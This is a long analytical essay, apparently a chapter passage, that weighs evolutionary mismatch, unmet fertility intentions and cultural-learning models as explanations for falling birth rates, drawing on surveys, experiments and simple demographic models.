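The wish for status could be the missing motive. *When social status gets in the way of reproduction in modern settings* (Yong, Lim and Li, 2023) begins with hunter-gatherers living in groups of up to about 150 people, most of them related. They had to share valuable food such as meat and could store little, so nobody became far richer than anyone else. Status came from age, skill and usefulness to the group. Someone who worried about falling behind could usually catch up, and a moderate rank was enough to find a partner and raise children.

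People now compare themselves with thousands of strangers, in cities and on screens, and some of those strangers always rank higher. Higher incomes do not end worry about status, because people judge it by comparison. Someone earning $30,000 where the average is $10,000 ranks higher than someone earning $50,000 where the average is $70,000. Yong and colleagues argue that the old response to low rank, working to raise it, therefore never stops. People spend their twenties and thirties on qualifications, careers and possessions, and delay marriage and children.

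They use this account to explain why births have fallen so far in East Asia. Women in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan averaged about six children in 1960. The average fell to 2.1 by 1975 in Singapore and by the mid-1980s in the other two. Yong and colleagues think that people in these societies depend heavily on formal marks of rank, such as degrees and job titles. Once most people have a degree, it no longer sets anyone apart, so everyone needs a higher one. When China banned companies from tutoring core school subjects for profit in 2021, many parents hired illegal tutors instead.

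The evidence that these pressures reduce births is weaker. *East Asian low marriage and birth rates* surveyed 243 people in Singapore and Australia. Singaporeans saw the available jobs as less prestigious than Australians did, and this was associated with less desire to marry and a wish for fewer children. The survey cannot separate the effect of competition for jobs from other differences between the two countries.

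Lim, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to isolate the desire for status in two experiments, reported in *Desire for social status affects marital and reproductive attitudes*. Hedrih (2023) describes the procedure in *Desire for social status may lead individuals to marry later*. The first experiment had 268 single, childless participants under 40. Some read a text asking them to imagine that climbing the social ladder was a major purpose of their life and that everyone they knew thought it important. The others imagined spending hours looking for lost keys. All participants then gave the ages at which they would like to marry and have a first child, and chose between putting everything into one child and dividing their time and money among several. The second experiment had 451 participants and added a group who read nothing. In both, the people who imagined striving for status leaned towards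 a single child and wanted to wait longer, by five to six years on average according to Hedrih.

Such a large shift after a short text is suspicious. Participants may have answered as the ambitious person in the scenario would. In their abstract, Lim and colleagues make a more modest claim, that the scenario moved people towards having fewer children and that this preference predicted a wish to delay. Either way, participants were stating wishes about an imagined life, and nobody recorded how many children they later had.

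Similar studies agree more about delay than about family size. PsyPost's *Individuals with high social mobility are more likely to delay having children* reports that people who had just read about good opportunities for moving up wanted more children, but wanted them later, than people who had read that moving up was hard. The effects were small. *Economic inequality and reproductive timing* reports that people have children later in more unequal countries and American states. Delay reduces the number of children people end up having only if they run out of time or change their minds, so these results don't directly imply smaller families. Yong and colleagues acknowledge that several steps of their account are unconfirmed, including that crowding creates a sense of competition and that this sense leads to fewer births.

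A bigger difficulty is that status still helps men have children. Yong and colleagues point out that Japanese men with full-time jobs and high incomes are the most likely to be married, and that South Korean men with more education, income and job security have more children. Swedish register data show the same pattern for men's incomes. A man who stopped competing for status would probably have fewer children, so his striving can't be a misfire in any simple sense.

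Competition could still lower births for everyone. If all the men in a generation spend four more years on qualifications, their ranking stays the same, but they may all marry about four years later and have fewer children. Each man has still responded sensibly to the others. Because selection acts on relative fitness, a delay shared by the whole generation is a different kind of failure from a moth circling a lamp.

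The individual version of the account needs evidence that people who put more into status leave fewer descendants than similar people who put in less. The best place to look is among women, because their childbearing years overlap with the years in which people build careers. Cully and Shenk (2024), in *Ecological Evolutionary Demography*, discuss a study of Mongolia by Alvergne and Lummaa. Wealthier Mongolians had more children once the researchers separated city from countryside, but more educated women had far fewer. Cully and Shenk take this as a hint that pursuing status could push fertility below the level that maximizes fitness. But schooling also raises the value of a mother's time, so status is only one possible explanation.

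Status may also matter before couples form. The Institute for Family Studies' *Lab-Made Babies Won't Solve the Fertility Crisis* describes a theory by Mads Larsen and colleagues, who attribute very low birth rates to contraception, women's economic independence and evolved differences in what men and women look for in a partner. On this theory, women who can support themselves and avoid pregnancy have less reason to settle for a man they don't find attractive, even if they want children. The Institute accepts some of its points about sex differences but objects that it takes too little account of what marriage is now like in rich countries.

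### Few deaths as a signal to have few births

Parents could also be responding to how safe childhood has become. *When parental care hurts* (Lawson and Chen, 2025) reports that fewer than half of children in present-day forager societies survive to adulthood. Extra care does little where parents can't prevent most deaths, so safer conditions favour smaller families with more attention for each child.

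This response could go too far even if parents follow the same rule as their ancestors. Suppose they want at least an 80 per cent chance that two of their children will grow up. If half of all children die, they need five births, which gives an 81 per cent chance. If only 1 per cent die, two births are enough. The average number of grown children per family then drops from 2.5 to just under 2. These parents are more likely than their ancestors to have two children who grow up, but they leave fewer descendants on average, even though they could easily have raised a third child.

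Parents invest more in each child than they used to. Lawson and Chen cite a study of 11 rich countries, in which mothers with a child under 13 spent 54 minutes a day on direct childcare in 1965 and 104 minutes in 2012. Fathers' time rose from 16 minutes to 59. Lawson and Chen argue that some parents now go past the point where more care helps the child, for instance by managing an adult son's or daughter's affairs. They describe this as a mismatch, but add that nobody has yet investigated whether it reduces the children's own reproduction.

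Low child mortality is a poor predictor of when people have small families. Birth rates in the United States were falling by 1800, many decades before child deaths began their lasting decline there. The baby boom came after child mortality had dropped a long way, and Amish farmers today have very large families although most of their children survive. Low mortality makes a small family safe, but people evidently do not always respond by having one.

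A related theory holds that people time their births according to the conditions they grew up in. Someone who grew up in a dangerous or unpredictable place would do well to start a family early, while someone who grew up in a safe place could wait. Tan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of economic uncertainty and socioeconomic status on reproductive timing*, found that thoughts of economic uncertainty made people who grew up poorer want children sooner and people who grew up richer want them later. A larger test used Canadian census data from 2006 and 2021 to compare the places where children grew up with births among young adults 15 years later. PsyPost's *Harsh childhood environments shape future reproduction* reports that the results did not always fit the theory.

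### Raising children with fewer helpers

Human mothers wean their babies earlier than other apes and have the next one sooner, even though human children depend on adults for much longer. Cully and Shenk explain that mothers can do this because they get help from fathers, grandmothers, older children and others. In *When not to have another baby*, Mace (2014) reports that children in many societies survive better when their maternal grandmother is present, and her own team found that grandmothers helped in rural Gambia. In such conditions, a woman who put off another baby until she had enough help could have lost fewer children.

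Many couples now live far from their relatives and work away from home. In Science News' *Pronatalists want more babies. Their solutions aren’t rooted in science*, Sear argues that workplaces have become incompatible with raising children, while women have not changed. She and others point out that in communities where women gather or grow food, mothers have usually combined work with childcare.

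However, losing helpers could lower births without any mismatch. Ancestral mothers with less help presumably also had fewer children, and this was adaptive. A mismatch would mean that modern parents feel unable to cope with a third child even though their money, washing machines and nurseries would allow them to raise one successfully. The Uppsala records suggest that Swedish parents could usually have done so, since people with more children had more descendants in later generations. But the records do not show that a lack of help stopped the others from having more children. Among rich countries, fertility is lower where fathers do little childcare, which fits both a mismatch and a sensible response to the cost of a mother's time.

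The evidence on grandmothers also concerns a different outcome. It mostly shows that they kept children alive, whereas a modern grandmother could raise fertility mainly by making another birth more attractive. (Relatives may also affect births through what they say, which is a matter of social learning.)

### Pets and screens

People who are drawn to babies may also be drawn to puppies, which have similarly large eyes and round faces. A dog could then partly satisfy the wish to care for something small, much as some male beetles try to mate with beer bottles. But people have lived with dogs for well over ten thousand years, and nearly all of them had large families. If childless couples today are more likely to keep dogs, that may be because they have no children. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow similar couples starting before they had a pet or a child.

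Screen entertainment is more plausibly new. Yong and colleagues suggest that games, virtual worlds and pornography may draw people away from finding partners, and they mention men who have "married" cartoon characters. They also cite an experiment in which men felt less committed to their partners after viewing pictures of attractive women. The marriages are extreme cases and the experiment found a short-term effect. They present the idea mainly as a subject for future research.

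The blogger Richard Hanania gives a popular version of this argument in *Why We've Been Thinking about the Fertility Crisis Wrong*, which compares the fall in births with obesity and points to a change in how much young people socialize. He attributes the fall partly to fewer people forming couples, because births among married Americans have been fairly stable. He concedes that this stability may be a statistical artefact. If people who don't want children increasingly stay single, those who still marry will have more children on average than a typical couple would have had before. Knowledge at Wharton's *Fertility Rates Are Declining. Is Tech to Blame?* describes a similar argument by the neuroscientists Michael Platt and Peter Sterling, who blame inequality and social isolation.

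Smartphones can't explain why fertility was below replacement level in most of Western Europe and North America by the late 1970s. At most, they could have contributed to the declines of the past fifteen years or so, including those in Thailand and Colombia.

### Whether the explanation can fail

Colleran finds "almost no theoretical work" on fertility decline from the mismatch perspective and therefore leaves it out of the rest of her review. Without a model that predicts how much a given change should reduce fertility, almost any outcome can count as a mismatch. If rich people have fewer children, a proponent can say that status distracts them, and if they have more, that status still attracts partners. Lam's objection to the embodied-capital theory, that misfiring preferences can fit almost any pattern after the fact, applies even more strongly to mismatch explanations. Mace also accepts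 that evolutionary models may fail to predict behaviour in surroundings new to the species.

Supporters can reasonably reply that the scarcity of models mainly affects the version of the mismatch idea based on sex and status. Colleran herself notes that the formal theories of embodied capital and inherited wealth borrow part of the idea, since they too describe responses that once raised fitness and may no longer do so. Little is known about how quickly people respond to changing cues, which Mace blames more on a shortage of evidence than of theory.

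Specific versions of the mismatch explanation can also be wrong. The early French decline refutes the claim that contraception alone explains small families, and the baby boom counts against any automatic response to low mortality. The status explanation is harder to test, but researchers could follow people who differ in how much they care about rank and count their children and grandchildren. Until someone does, that explanation is plausible but unproven, and calling small families a mismatch adds little to the finding that they reduce fitness.

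### Old motives with new consequences

If some version of the account is right, people have much the same basic motives as their ancestors, and only the consequences of those motives have changed. Claim (a), that humans do not consciously aim at fitness, would then be as true of foragers with five children as of modern couples with one. Claim (b), that human behaviour no longer maximizes fitness, would be true because people's surroundings changed. A baby born today and raised among foragers would probably grow up to have about as many children as the foragers do. Claim (c), about how badly selection's objective has fared, would remain open, because a motive can leave individuals with fewer descendants while the population keeps growing.

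Unchanged motives can lead people to want different things. A French farmer who practised withdrawal in 1790 may have wanted fewer children than his great-grandfather did because of an old motive, such as wanting to leave his children enough land to marry on.

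## Checking what people want: the desire for children and unmet intentions

Small families could mean that people want few children, or that they want more and something stops them. Birth registers don't show which, because they record one birth both for a woman who wanted only one child and for a woman who wanted four but could conceive only once. The difference matters for claim (a), that humans do not consciously aim at fitness. If most couples wanted as many children as they could raise, their wishes would come close to what selection favours, and obstacles would explain most small families.

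### Whether people have an evolved wish for children

Many people want a child before they conceive one. They would not have needed this wish to reproduce if selection had relied only on a desire for sex and tenderness toward babies. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) cites a 1995 American survey in which 2 per cent of women aged 15 to 44 had sought medical help in the past year to become pregnant or prevent a miscarriage, and another 13 per cent had done so earlier. A desire for sex does not explain those visits. It is less clear whether selection favoured the wish directly, since people also learn from those around them that adults have children.

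An intermediate position is that people evolved a disposition to nurture, not a wish for children as such. Humans can notice their own dispositions, so they turn this one into a conscious wish for a baby, which social expectations then strengthen. On this view, most women would want at least one child, but the disposition would not favour any particular number beyond that.

In a model Miller proposed in 1994, people have lasting traits that make the idea of children more or less attractive. These traits lead to desires, some desires become intentions, and some intentions lead to births. An evolved disposition could therefore strongly affect whether someone likes the idea of a baby but only weakly affect how many children they have, because the later steps also depend on partners, money and health.

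The most direct evidence for an evolved desire for children concerns "baby fever", an intense longing for a child of one's own. *Baby longing and men's reproductive motivation* used Finnish surveys to compare the sexes. Both men and women reported having felt this longing at least once, but more men than women said they had never felt it, and more women said they had felt it often.

*Think about it all the time* (Rotkirch, 2026) describes what Finns remembered about first feeling baby fever, a longing for a child. Most said it began in their youth, while they were already trying for a baby, or in no particular situation. About one in seven traced it to falling in love or being in a steady relationship, and about as many to the birth of a friend's or relative's child. Rotkirch infers from the lack of clear triggers that hormones, personality and unnoticed bodily cues matter. But people can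 also absorb a wish from their surroundings without remembering how. The share who had ever felt baby fever was much lower in 2023 than in 2007. Genes cannot have changed noticeably in sixteen years, so even if the capacity for this longing is inherited, whether people feel it depends heavily on circumstances.

Rotkirch also describes an American experiment by Nelson-Coffey and Cavanaugh, in which young adults who looked at positive pictures of parents and children reported a stronger longing for a baby than control groups, largely because the pictures made them feel empathy. This fits the nurturing view, since tenderness toward other people's children seems to have led to a wish for their own. However, the experiment did not measure births. A Chinese study found that people who watched more baby videos wanted children more, but people who already want a baby are more likely to watch such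 videos.

Berg, Lawson and Rotkirch used Finnish registers to study actual births. They found that people born between 1960 and 1980 had their first child earlier if a parent or sibling had died, and later if parenthood would cost them more income. Rotkirch suggests that a death in the family may signal a short life or the loss of a relative's help, and she expects either to lead to earlier births. Her expectation about lost help is debatable, because theories that stress the importance of helpers predict that a woman without them will wait.

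All this is good evidence that many people want children for their own sake, and that the wish is not just a by-product of wanting sex. The studies do not show whether selection favoured this wish directly or whether it develops from a more general tenderness. They also provide little evidence about how many children people want.

### Four numbers that surveys can measure

Surveys ask about family size in several ways, and one person's answers can differ. Suppose a woman of 36 has one child. She thinks two is the right number for a family but would have liked three herself. Her husband will agree to only one more, so she plans to have two in all. They have been trying for two years without success, and she now doubts they will have a second.

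| Number | What the survey asks | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | How many children are best for a family in general | 2 |
| Desired | How many she would choose for herself | 3 |
| Intended | How many she plans to have | 2 |
| Expected | How many she thinks she will have | 1 |

*Unrealized fertility in demography* (Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway, 2025), a review of research on people who have fewer children than they want, stresses the difference between desires and intentions. An intention is a commitment to act, so people lower it when they meet an obstacle. A question about the ideal number of children for families in general is more likely to measure social norms than the respondent's own wishes. Researchers do not always distinguish these terms, and many surveys use "ideal" for the number a person would choose for herself.

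The age at which people are asked also matters, because as they get older their intentions move toward the number of children they have. A woman of 45 who once planned three and had one will usually say that she intends to have one, so her intentions no longer show any shortfall. Her desires are a better guide, though she may have persuaded herself that she only ever wanted one. Answers about desires can also overstate the shortfall, if people name a number without considering their circumstances.

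### Why so many people say two

In 2000 the National Research Council found that young women in most low-fertility countries still expected to have two children on average. In 2011, women aged 15 to 24 in the European Union intended to have 2.1. Expected and intended family sizes stayed near replacement level while actual fertility was well below it. In 2003 the demographer Morgan saw the widespread intention to have two children as a reason to think very low fertility need not last.

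Birth patterns also suggest that the desire for another child weakens after the second. In Italy, the TFR fell from 2.34 in the late 1950s to 1.29 in the early 1990s, and two-thirds of the fall came from third and later births. Fourth and later births fell from 0.51 per woman to 0.05. First births fell only from 0.85 to 0.64, and the National Research Council attributes almost nine-tenths of that change to women having their first child later.

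One explanation for this pattern is that parents get most of what they want from children, such as affection and the experience of being a parent, from the first one or two. A third child adds less of this but still takes time and money. Another explanation is social pressure, which is strong for the first and second child and weaker after that. A third explanation is that young people who have never thought hard about the question describe a standard family of two parents and two children. If so, part of the clustering comes from how people answer surveys and is weak evidence of their feelings.

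The preference for two children is not fixed, however. Women who grew up with many siblings tend to want larger families. In Gabon, where the total fertility rate is 3.6, almost 60 per cent of women aged 45 to 49 had fewer children than they wanted. A preference that selection had set at a particular number should not vary this much between places or change this quickly.

The desire for children may now be weakening. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *More People Want to Remain Childless* (2023) describes research in Finland, where births have fallen sharply despite excellent conditions for families. *Birth Cohort Changes in Fertility Ideals* (2023) examines how many children Finnish men and women born between 1970 and 1994 considered ideal. As the institute's headline indicates, the wish to have no children has become more common. This counts against the idea that an evolved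 disposition to nurture guarantees that almost everyone will want at least one child.

### Whether men want more children than women

In many surveys men say they want more children than women do, and some evolutionary writers have concluded that small families suit women's reproductive interests better than men's. Women bear the physical burden of pregnancy, so they might have evolved to want fewer children. If that were right, births would have fallen partly because women gained the power to act on an adaptive preference.

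Moya, Snopkowski and Sear, in *What Do Men Want?*, doubt this. In developing countries, husbands and wives usually agree about the ideal number. Where they disagree, the man is more likely to want more, but sometimes the woman does. Moya and colleagues also built a model of how long a couple should wait between births. The woman's fitness is

W_f = I + M × R

where I is the chance that her present baby survives, M is the chance that she survives herself, and R is her expected future reproduction if she does. Waiting longer raises I and M but lowers R, because she is getting older. For the man, the last term also depends on P, the probability that he will be the father of her next child:

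W_m = I + M × R × P

If the couple stay together for life and are faithful, P is 1 and their interests are identical. If not, either of them may do better with a longer gap. Suppose I is 0.70 and M × R is 1.8 with a short gap, while I is 0.95 and M × R is 1.5 with a long gap. The woman does slightly better with the short gap (2.50 against 2.45). But if the man has only a 60 per cent chance of fathering her later children whichever gap they choose, he does better with the long gap (1.85 against 1.78), because he can be sure only of the present baby. A man who could easily find another wife might prefer shorter gaps, but few men can.

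Moya and colleagues also criticize the inference, drawn from Penn and Smith's study of North American couples, that women evolved a preference for small families that men had overruled. The study found that having children increased women's risk of death more than men's, but the extra deaths among women seem too few to have outweighed the gain from another child. Such a preference is therefore unlikely to have evolved.

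### How far people fall short

Researchers often measure unmet desire for children by comparing a country's average ideal family size with its total fertility rate (TFR). Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway cite one such comparison by Bongaarts, which found an average shortfall of 0.44 children across 13 European countries. Bongaarts adjusted the TFR for postponed births, but following one group of women through their lives is even better.

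Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway describe a 2019 study by Beaujouan and Berghammer of women in 19 European countries and the United States, mostly born in the early 1970s. It compared the number of children women said at ages 20 to 24 that they intended to have with the average number their cohort had by about 40. In every country the cohort had fewer children than it had intended. The gap was more than 0.6 children per woman in Italy, Greece and Spain, and relatively small in France, Britain and the United States. In Austria, women had intended to have 1.95 children on average and had 1.67.

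The gap between intentions and outcomes was even clearer for childlessness. Of the Austrian women, 5.8 per cent had intended to have no children, but 19.9 per cent had none. About 22 per cent of women in Spain and Italy remained childless, although very few had planned to. In Central and Eastern Europe, almost nobody intended to be childless and only about 10 to 12 per cent were, despite weaker economies. Strong disapproval of childlessness there probably kept both figures low.

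The results by education use the intentions of women aged 25 to 29, most of whom had finished studying. The table gives the gap in children per woman for some of the countries.

| Country | Less educated women | Highly educated women |
|---|---|---|
| Spain and Switzerland | about 0.3 | about 0.9 |
| Italy | 0.6–0.7 | 0.6–0.7 |
| Netherlands | 0.4–0.5 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Norway, Germany, Austria, Czech Republic | under 0.3 | under 0.3 |

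In most countries, highly educated women fell furthest short of the number of children they had intended to have. They were no more likely than other women to have intended to be childless, and they had not consistently intended smaller families. Their smaller families therefore came mostly from what happened after their mid-twenties.

The average gap between intended and actual family size can be small even when many people miss their intentions, because people who have more children than they planned offset those who have fewer. Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway cite a study by Morgan and Rackin that followed the same Americans from young adulthood into their forties. By then, 35 per cent of women and 43 per cent of men had fewer children than they had intended, though the average gap for women was only about a quarter of a child. Unplanned births, especially among less educated women, probably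 help keep the average gap small in the United States.

Women in countries with high fertility also have fewer children than they want. Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway compared 24 countries in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America. In three-quarters of them, more than 40 per cent of women aged 45 to 49 wanted more children than they had. In Hong Kong, where the TFR is below 1, the share was almost 60 per cent, about the same as in Gabon. In Nepal, where women have and want about two children, it was below 10 per cent.

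These shares depend heavily on which question is asked. Casterline and Han found that 45 per cent of women aged 44 to 48 in sub-Saharan Africa had fewer children than they desired, but only 18 per cent of the same women said that they wanted another child. Some of those with fewer than they desired may have given up hoping for another because they knew they could no longer conceive. A 2025 report by the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA), cited by Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway, used an online survey of people aged 50 to 88 in 14 countries. The share with fewer children than they wanted ranged from 19 per cent in Nigeria to 40 per cent in Indonesia. Older Nigerians who answer online surveys are unlikely to be typical, so these figures are hard to compare with the others.

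### What keeps people from having the children they want

Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway identify two reasons people may have fewer children than they want. They may lower their intentions because a child seems incompatible with their work, income or relationship. Or they may keep the intention but be unable to carry it out, usually because of infertility. The first can lead to the second, since someone who waits for better conditions may find that she can no longer conceive.

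Kaplan and colleagues attributed fertility below two children to delayed childbearing and expected such low fertility mainly among educated people. They also noted that better contraception prevents births that used to make up for other people's shortfalls. Suppose that 100 women each want two children. If 25 have one child, 25 have three and the rest have two, they average two. If contraception cuts the number with three children to 5, the average drops to 1.8, although nobody's wishes have changed. If delay then raises the number with one child to 35, the average drops to 1.7.

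The education figures partly support this claim. Highly educated women fell furthest short in most of the countries, and most of all in Spain and Switzerland. But in Norway the gap was small at every level of education, and in Italy it was as large for less educated women as for graduates, so longer education does not by itself produce a large gap. Norway makes it easier to combine a job with small children, so women there may have lost less by waiting. Kaplan and colleagues themselves thought more direct evidence about the causes of delay was needed.

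The incentives to wait are strong. In the Finnish register study, women from well-off families would have done best financially by having their first child at 32.2, but on average they had it at 29.2. Highly educated Finnish women now have their first child at over 31 on average. In *20 proposals to support fertility*, Rotkirch (2025) reports that the share of childless adults has grown quickly and that the fall in Finnish births since 2011 came mainly from fewer first births, whereas the earlier Italian decline came mostly from the disappearance of large families.

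Women's ability to conceive declines steeply between 35 and 45, so a woman who first tries to conceive at 38 has little time to have a second child. Disease and other factors can also cause infertility. Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway cite European research in which men and women who reported a history of infertility were more likely to have fewer children than their ideal. This does not show how much of the total gap between ideal and actual family size infertility explains.

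Lack of a partner is one of the most common reasons in the literature for having fewer children than intended. Some people never find a suitable partner, others separate before having a second child, and in some couples the partner who wants fewer children prevails. Survey questions about how many children a person wants usually don't capture any of this, because a woman of 22 can state an intention without having a partner.

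Some people worry that they can't afford to house and feed another child, while others could do so but couldn't also afford the education they think each child needs. Spéder and Bálint, in *Heterogeneity in realization of short-term fertility intentions across Europe*, find that people who plan to have a child soon are more likely to do so in countries where jobs are secure, inflation is low and the welfare state is strong. Countries differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a study that followed the same people through good and bad economic times.

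Finally, people change their minds about how many children they want. *Reasons to Postpone Childbearing during Fertility Decline in Finland* surveyed people aged 20 to 44 who did not plan to have a child soon. Their reasons fell into three groups: an uncertain life situation, a preference for their current way of life, and already having all the children they wanted. Only the first is clearly an obstacle. Someone who planned three children at 22 and was happy to stop at one has a gap between intended and achieved fertility, but not necessarily an unmet wish. Researchers often cannot tell from a survey whether she discovered that she liked her life as it was or came to terms with something she could not change.

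### If everyone had the number they wanted

The Austrian women had 1.67 children on average, 0.43 below the replacement level of about 2.1. If every woman had had the number she intended at 20 to 24, the average would have been 1.95, or 0.15 below replacement. By this rough calculation, meeting everyone's intentions would have removed about two-thirds of the shortfall (0.28 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 65 per cent).

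That is probably an upper limit on what removing obstacles could have done, since some of these women freely changed their minds. If half the gap came from such changes, removing obstacles would have eliminated only about a third of the shortfall. The result also varies by country. American women born between 1957 and 1964 intended to have 2.22 children and had 1.97, so meeting all their intentions would have raised their fertility above replacement level.

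Obstacles therefore explain a substantial part of very low fertility, but they give little support to the idea that modern people would maximize fitness if they could. If fitness rises in proportion to the number of children, as it did in the Uppsala records, then compared with Austrian women who averaged 1.67 children, those who averaged 1.95 would have had about 17 per cent more fitness, and those who averaged four would have had about 2.4 times as much. Even if every Austrian woman had had the number of children she intended, the average would still have been below two.

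Some people who say they want two children may well do so because they cannot imagine affording three, and would want more if housing were cheap and childcare free. If so, surveys understate how many wishes are blocked. But even if people wanted three on average, they would want smaller families than those that left the most descendants in Uppsala. Most couples who are content with two would hardly have two more on learning that this would roughly double their descendants. Their wish for children is real, but whether or not loving one's children counts as caring about one's genes, that wish is satisfied long before further children would stop adding to their fitness.

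## Checking whether small families spread by social learning

Many couples are content with two children in countries where their great-grandparents had six, and genes cannot have changed much in three generations. People may have learned from those around them how large a family should be. Cultural evolution is the study of how learned beliefs and habits spread through populations. Colleran notes that the field's founding books, from the 1980s, used the fall in births as a standard example of learning that keeps people from maximizing their genetic fitness.

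A gene passes only from parents to their children, so a gene that reduces births also reduces its own spread. People learn habits from their parents (vertical transmission), from teachers and other elders (oblique transmission), and from friends of their own age (horizontal transmission). A childless teacher can therefore still influence the habits of hundreds of pupils.

### How a habit that costs children can spread

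Suppose that some women in a population follow a small-family habit and raise two children each, while the rest raise three. Let q be the share of women with the habit. If daughters simply copied their mothers, the share in the next generation would be

q_v = 2q/[2q + 3(1 − q)] = 2q/(3 − q)

A habit that 10 per cent of women followed would drop to 7 per cent in one generation and to about 1 per cent in five. Now suppose that each daughter who did not learn the habit from her mother also gets to know one other woman of her own age, and that if this woman has the habit, the daughter adopts it with probability h. The share becomes

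q′ = q_v + (1 − q_v) × h × q_v

The first term is the share left after women with the habit have had fewer daughters, and the second is the share who learn it from someone else. The table uses h = 0.8 and adds a case in which each daughter gets to know two other women.

| Generation | Mothers only | Mothers and one other woman | Mothers and two other women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
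| 1 | 7% | 12% | 17% |
| 2 | 5% | 14% | 28% |
| 3 | 3% | 17% | 45% |
| 4 | 2% | 21% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 25% | 87% |

In the last column, the average number of children falls from 2.9 to 2.1 in five generations, although women with the habit always have one child fewer than the others. While the habit is rare, births multiply its share by about two-thirds each generation, and learning from one other woman multiplies it by 1 + h. The habit therefore spreads if (2/3)(1 + h) is more than 1, or h is more than a half.

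In the example, small families have an advantage because women can pick up the habit from others but never drop it. If a woman with the habit were just as likely to switch after meeting a woman with three children, switches in the two directions would cancel out, and the habit would shrink as in the first column. So learning from peers and teachers can explain small families only if something makes people more likely to learn to have small families than large ones. The main models differ in what that is.

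### Copying people who gave up children for position

Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two founders of the field, start from the competition for high positions, which are scarce, whereas most people can become parents. People who put off marriage to study and work have an advantage in this competition, so the positions tend to go to people with fewer children. Managers, teachers and politicians are also more visible than most parents, and others copy them.

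This tendency to learn from admired people is called prestige bias. It probably evolved because working out which habits made someone successful is difficult, and copying many of them was easier and usually worked. But people also copy habits that had nothing to do with the success, or that reduce fitness. *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, an Overcoming Bias post in which the economist Robin Hanson quotes from Richerson and Boyd's book *Not by Genes Alone*, describes an experiment on whose opinions people adopt. People asked about student activism were as likely to adopt the opinion of an expert on the Ming dynasty as that of an expert on activism.

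This argument covers the first two of Colleran's three phases, which are the origin, spread and maintenance of small families. In this account, some people had few children because they were competing for posts, and others copied them. It predicts that small families begin among people of high status and then spread to those of lower status. It also predicts that communities closed to outside influence will keep having large families, and Richerson and Boyd point to the Amish and the Hutterites, who have kept having many children despite considerable wealth. But the Hutterites also oppose contraception, and farmers whose children will farm have less reason to pay for long schooling, so economic theories can explain these communities too.

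Prestige bias should also lead people to copy larger families once admired people have them. In the Swedish registers, higher earners came to have more children than other people, yet the country's births have since fallen. Young Swedes may not admire high earners, so Sweden is at best a neutral case for the theory.

### Hearing less from relatives

*Influences on Communication about Reproduction* (Newson, Postmes and colleagues, 2006) proposes the kin influence hypothesis, which holds that family size norms depend on who people talk to. Relatives share genes with a person's children, so they should encourage childbearing slightly more than other people do. In a village where people talk mostly to relatives, this encouragement keeps large families normal. When people move away for school and work, they talk more with non-relatives, and norms gradually shift, partly through beliefs that are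 not about family size. For example, a couple who believe that every child needs a separate room and can afford only a three-bedroom house will stop at two children.

Newson and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why humans evolved to let other people's opinions influence how many children they have. They suggest that ancestral mothers needed their group's help to raise children, and risked losing that help if they took more than their share. Following the group's view was fairly safe as long as many of its members were relatives.

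In their model, each young person learns from one relative, whose influence has weight A, and one unrelated person, whose influence has weight 1 − A. Relatives with the small-family norm sometimes teach the large-family norm anyway, and unrelated people with the large-family norm sometimes teach the small-family one. If both happen with the same probability b, the share p of people with the large-family norm changes to

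p′ = p + A × b × (1 − p) − (1 − A) × b × p

If we ignore that people with the large-family norm have more children, the share of people who hold it, p, eventually settles at relatives' share of the influence, A. If relatives have 80 per cent of the influence, 80 per cent of people end up holding the norm, and if relatives' influence drops to 20 per cent, the share holding the norm drops to 20 per cent too.

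Newson and colleagues argue that even a weak bias can have a large effect within a few generations. But if the bias, b, is 5 per cent and relatives' share of influence, A, suddenly falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the share of people with the large-family norm falls only from 80 to 71 per cent in three generations. Selection, the next step of the model, is a bigger problem for their argument. If people with the large-family norm have three children for every two that others have, their share settles at about 92 per cent, even with A at 0.2. For it to settle below 40 per cent, b would have to be about a half. Newson and colleagues acknowledge that selection helps to keep fertility up, but add that it may weaken, or even favour small families, once people learn mostly from non-parents. That would return to Richerson and Boyd's argument that people with fewer children win the positions of influence.

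They also tested whether relatives judge these decisions differently. Since they couldn't listen in on private conversations, they asked 379 women aged 25 and over, most of them British, to read one of 16 versions of a story. In each, a childless woman called Nicola asks an older woman, Barbara, whether she should have a baby. Barbara is either Nicola's mother or her friend, and Nicola is in her early twenties or early thirties. Nicola is also in one of four situations: happily married with a career, stepmother to two boys, married to a dying man, or single and thinking of raising a child alone. The participants wrote Barbara's reply and then gave their own opinion.

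Overall, women who had written as Nicola's mother were not clearly more in favour of a baby than women who had written as her friend. When Nicola's husband was dying, the odds of favouring pregnancy were less than a third as high in the mother's role as in the friend's. When Nicola was a career wife or a stepmother, the odds were about twice as high in the mother's role, but that difference was not statistically significant. These results are for the women's own opinions, and the role made no clear difference to the replies they wrote for Barbara.

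Newson and colleagues think their results support their hypothesis, because a mother who cares about her descendants should favour a baby in good circumstances and advise against one in bad circumstances. But the only firm result was that playing a mother made women more cautious, which would tend to lower births. The hypothesis can explain why births fell as relatives lost influence only if relatives encourage more births on the whole. Social norms had a much larger effect than the role. The odds of a reply in favour of pregnancy were about a tenth as high when Nicola was single as when her husband was dying, and the difference was similar whether Barbara was her mother or her friend.

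### Schooling as a carrier of small-family norms

Other models focus on education, without assuming that it makes children more expensive. In a 2004 model by Ihara and Feldman, parents pass on a preference for high or low education. As average schooling rises, young people learn more from teachers and others in the older generation and less from their parents. People with fewer children are slightly overrepresented among these influential elders because they have more time to win such positions. This is enough for the preference for small families to spread along with the preference for schooling, provided that schooling greatly increases learning from people other than parents.

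Kendal, Ihara and Feldman added learning from friends and a tendency to conform. The journal version of their model is Denton, Kendal and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural niche construction with application to fertility control*. If children are equally likely to take after either parent, and everyone prefers a high level of schooling, acceptance of contraception spreads from a small start when

(1 − f/2) × [1 + h(1 − ψ)(1 + γ)] > 1

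Here f is the fraction by which couples who both accept contraception have fewer children than couples who both reject it, h is the readiness to learn from peers, ψ is the strength of conformity, and γ is the extra learning from peers that comes with an educated population. Where nobody prefers high schooling, the factor (1 + γ) drops out.

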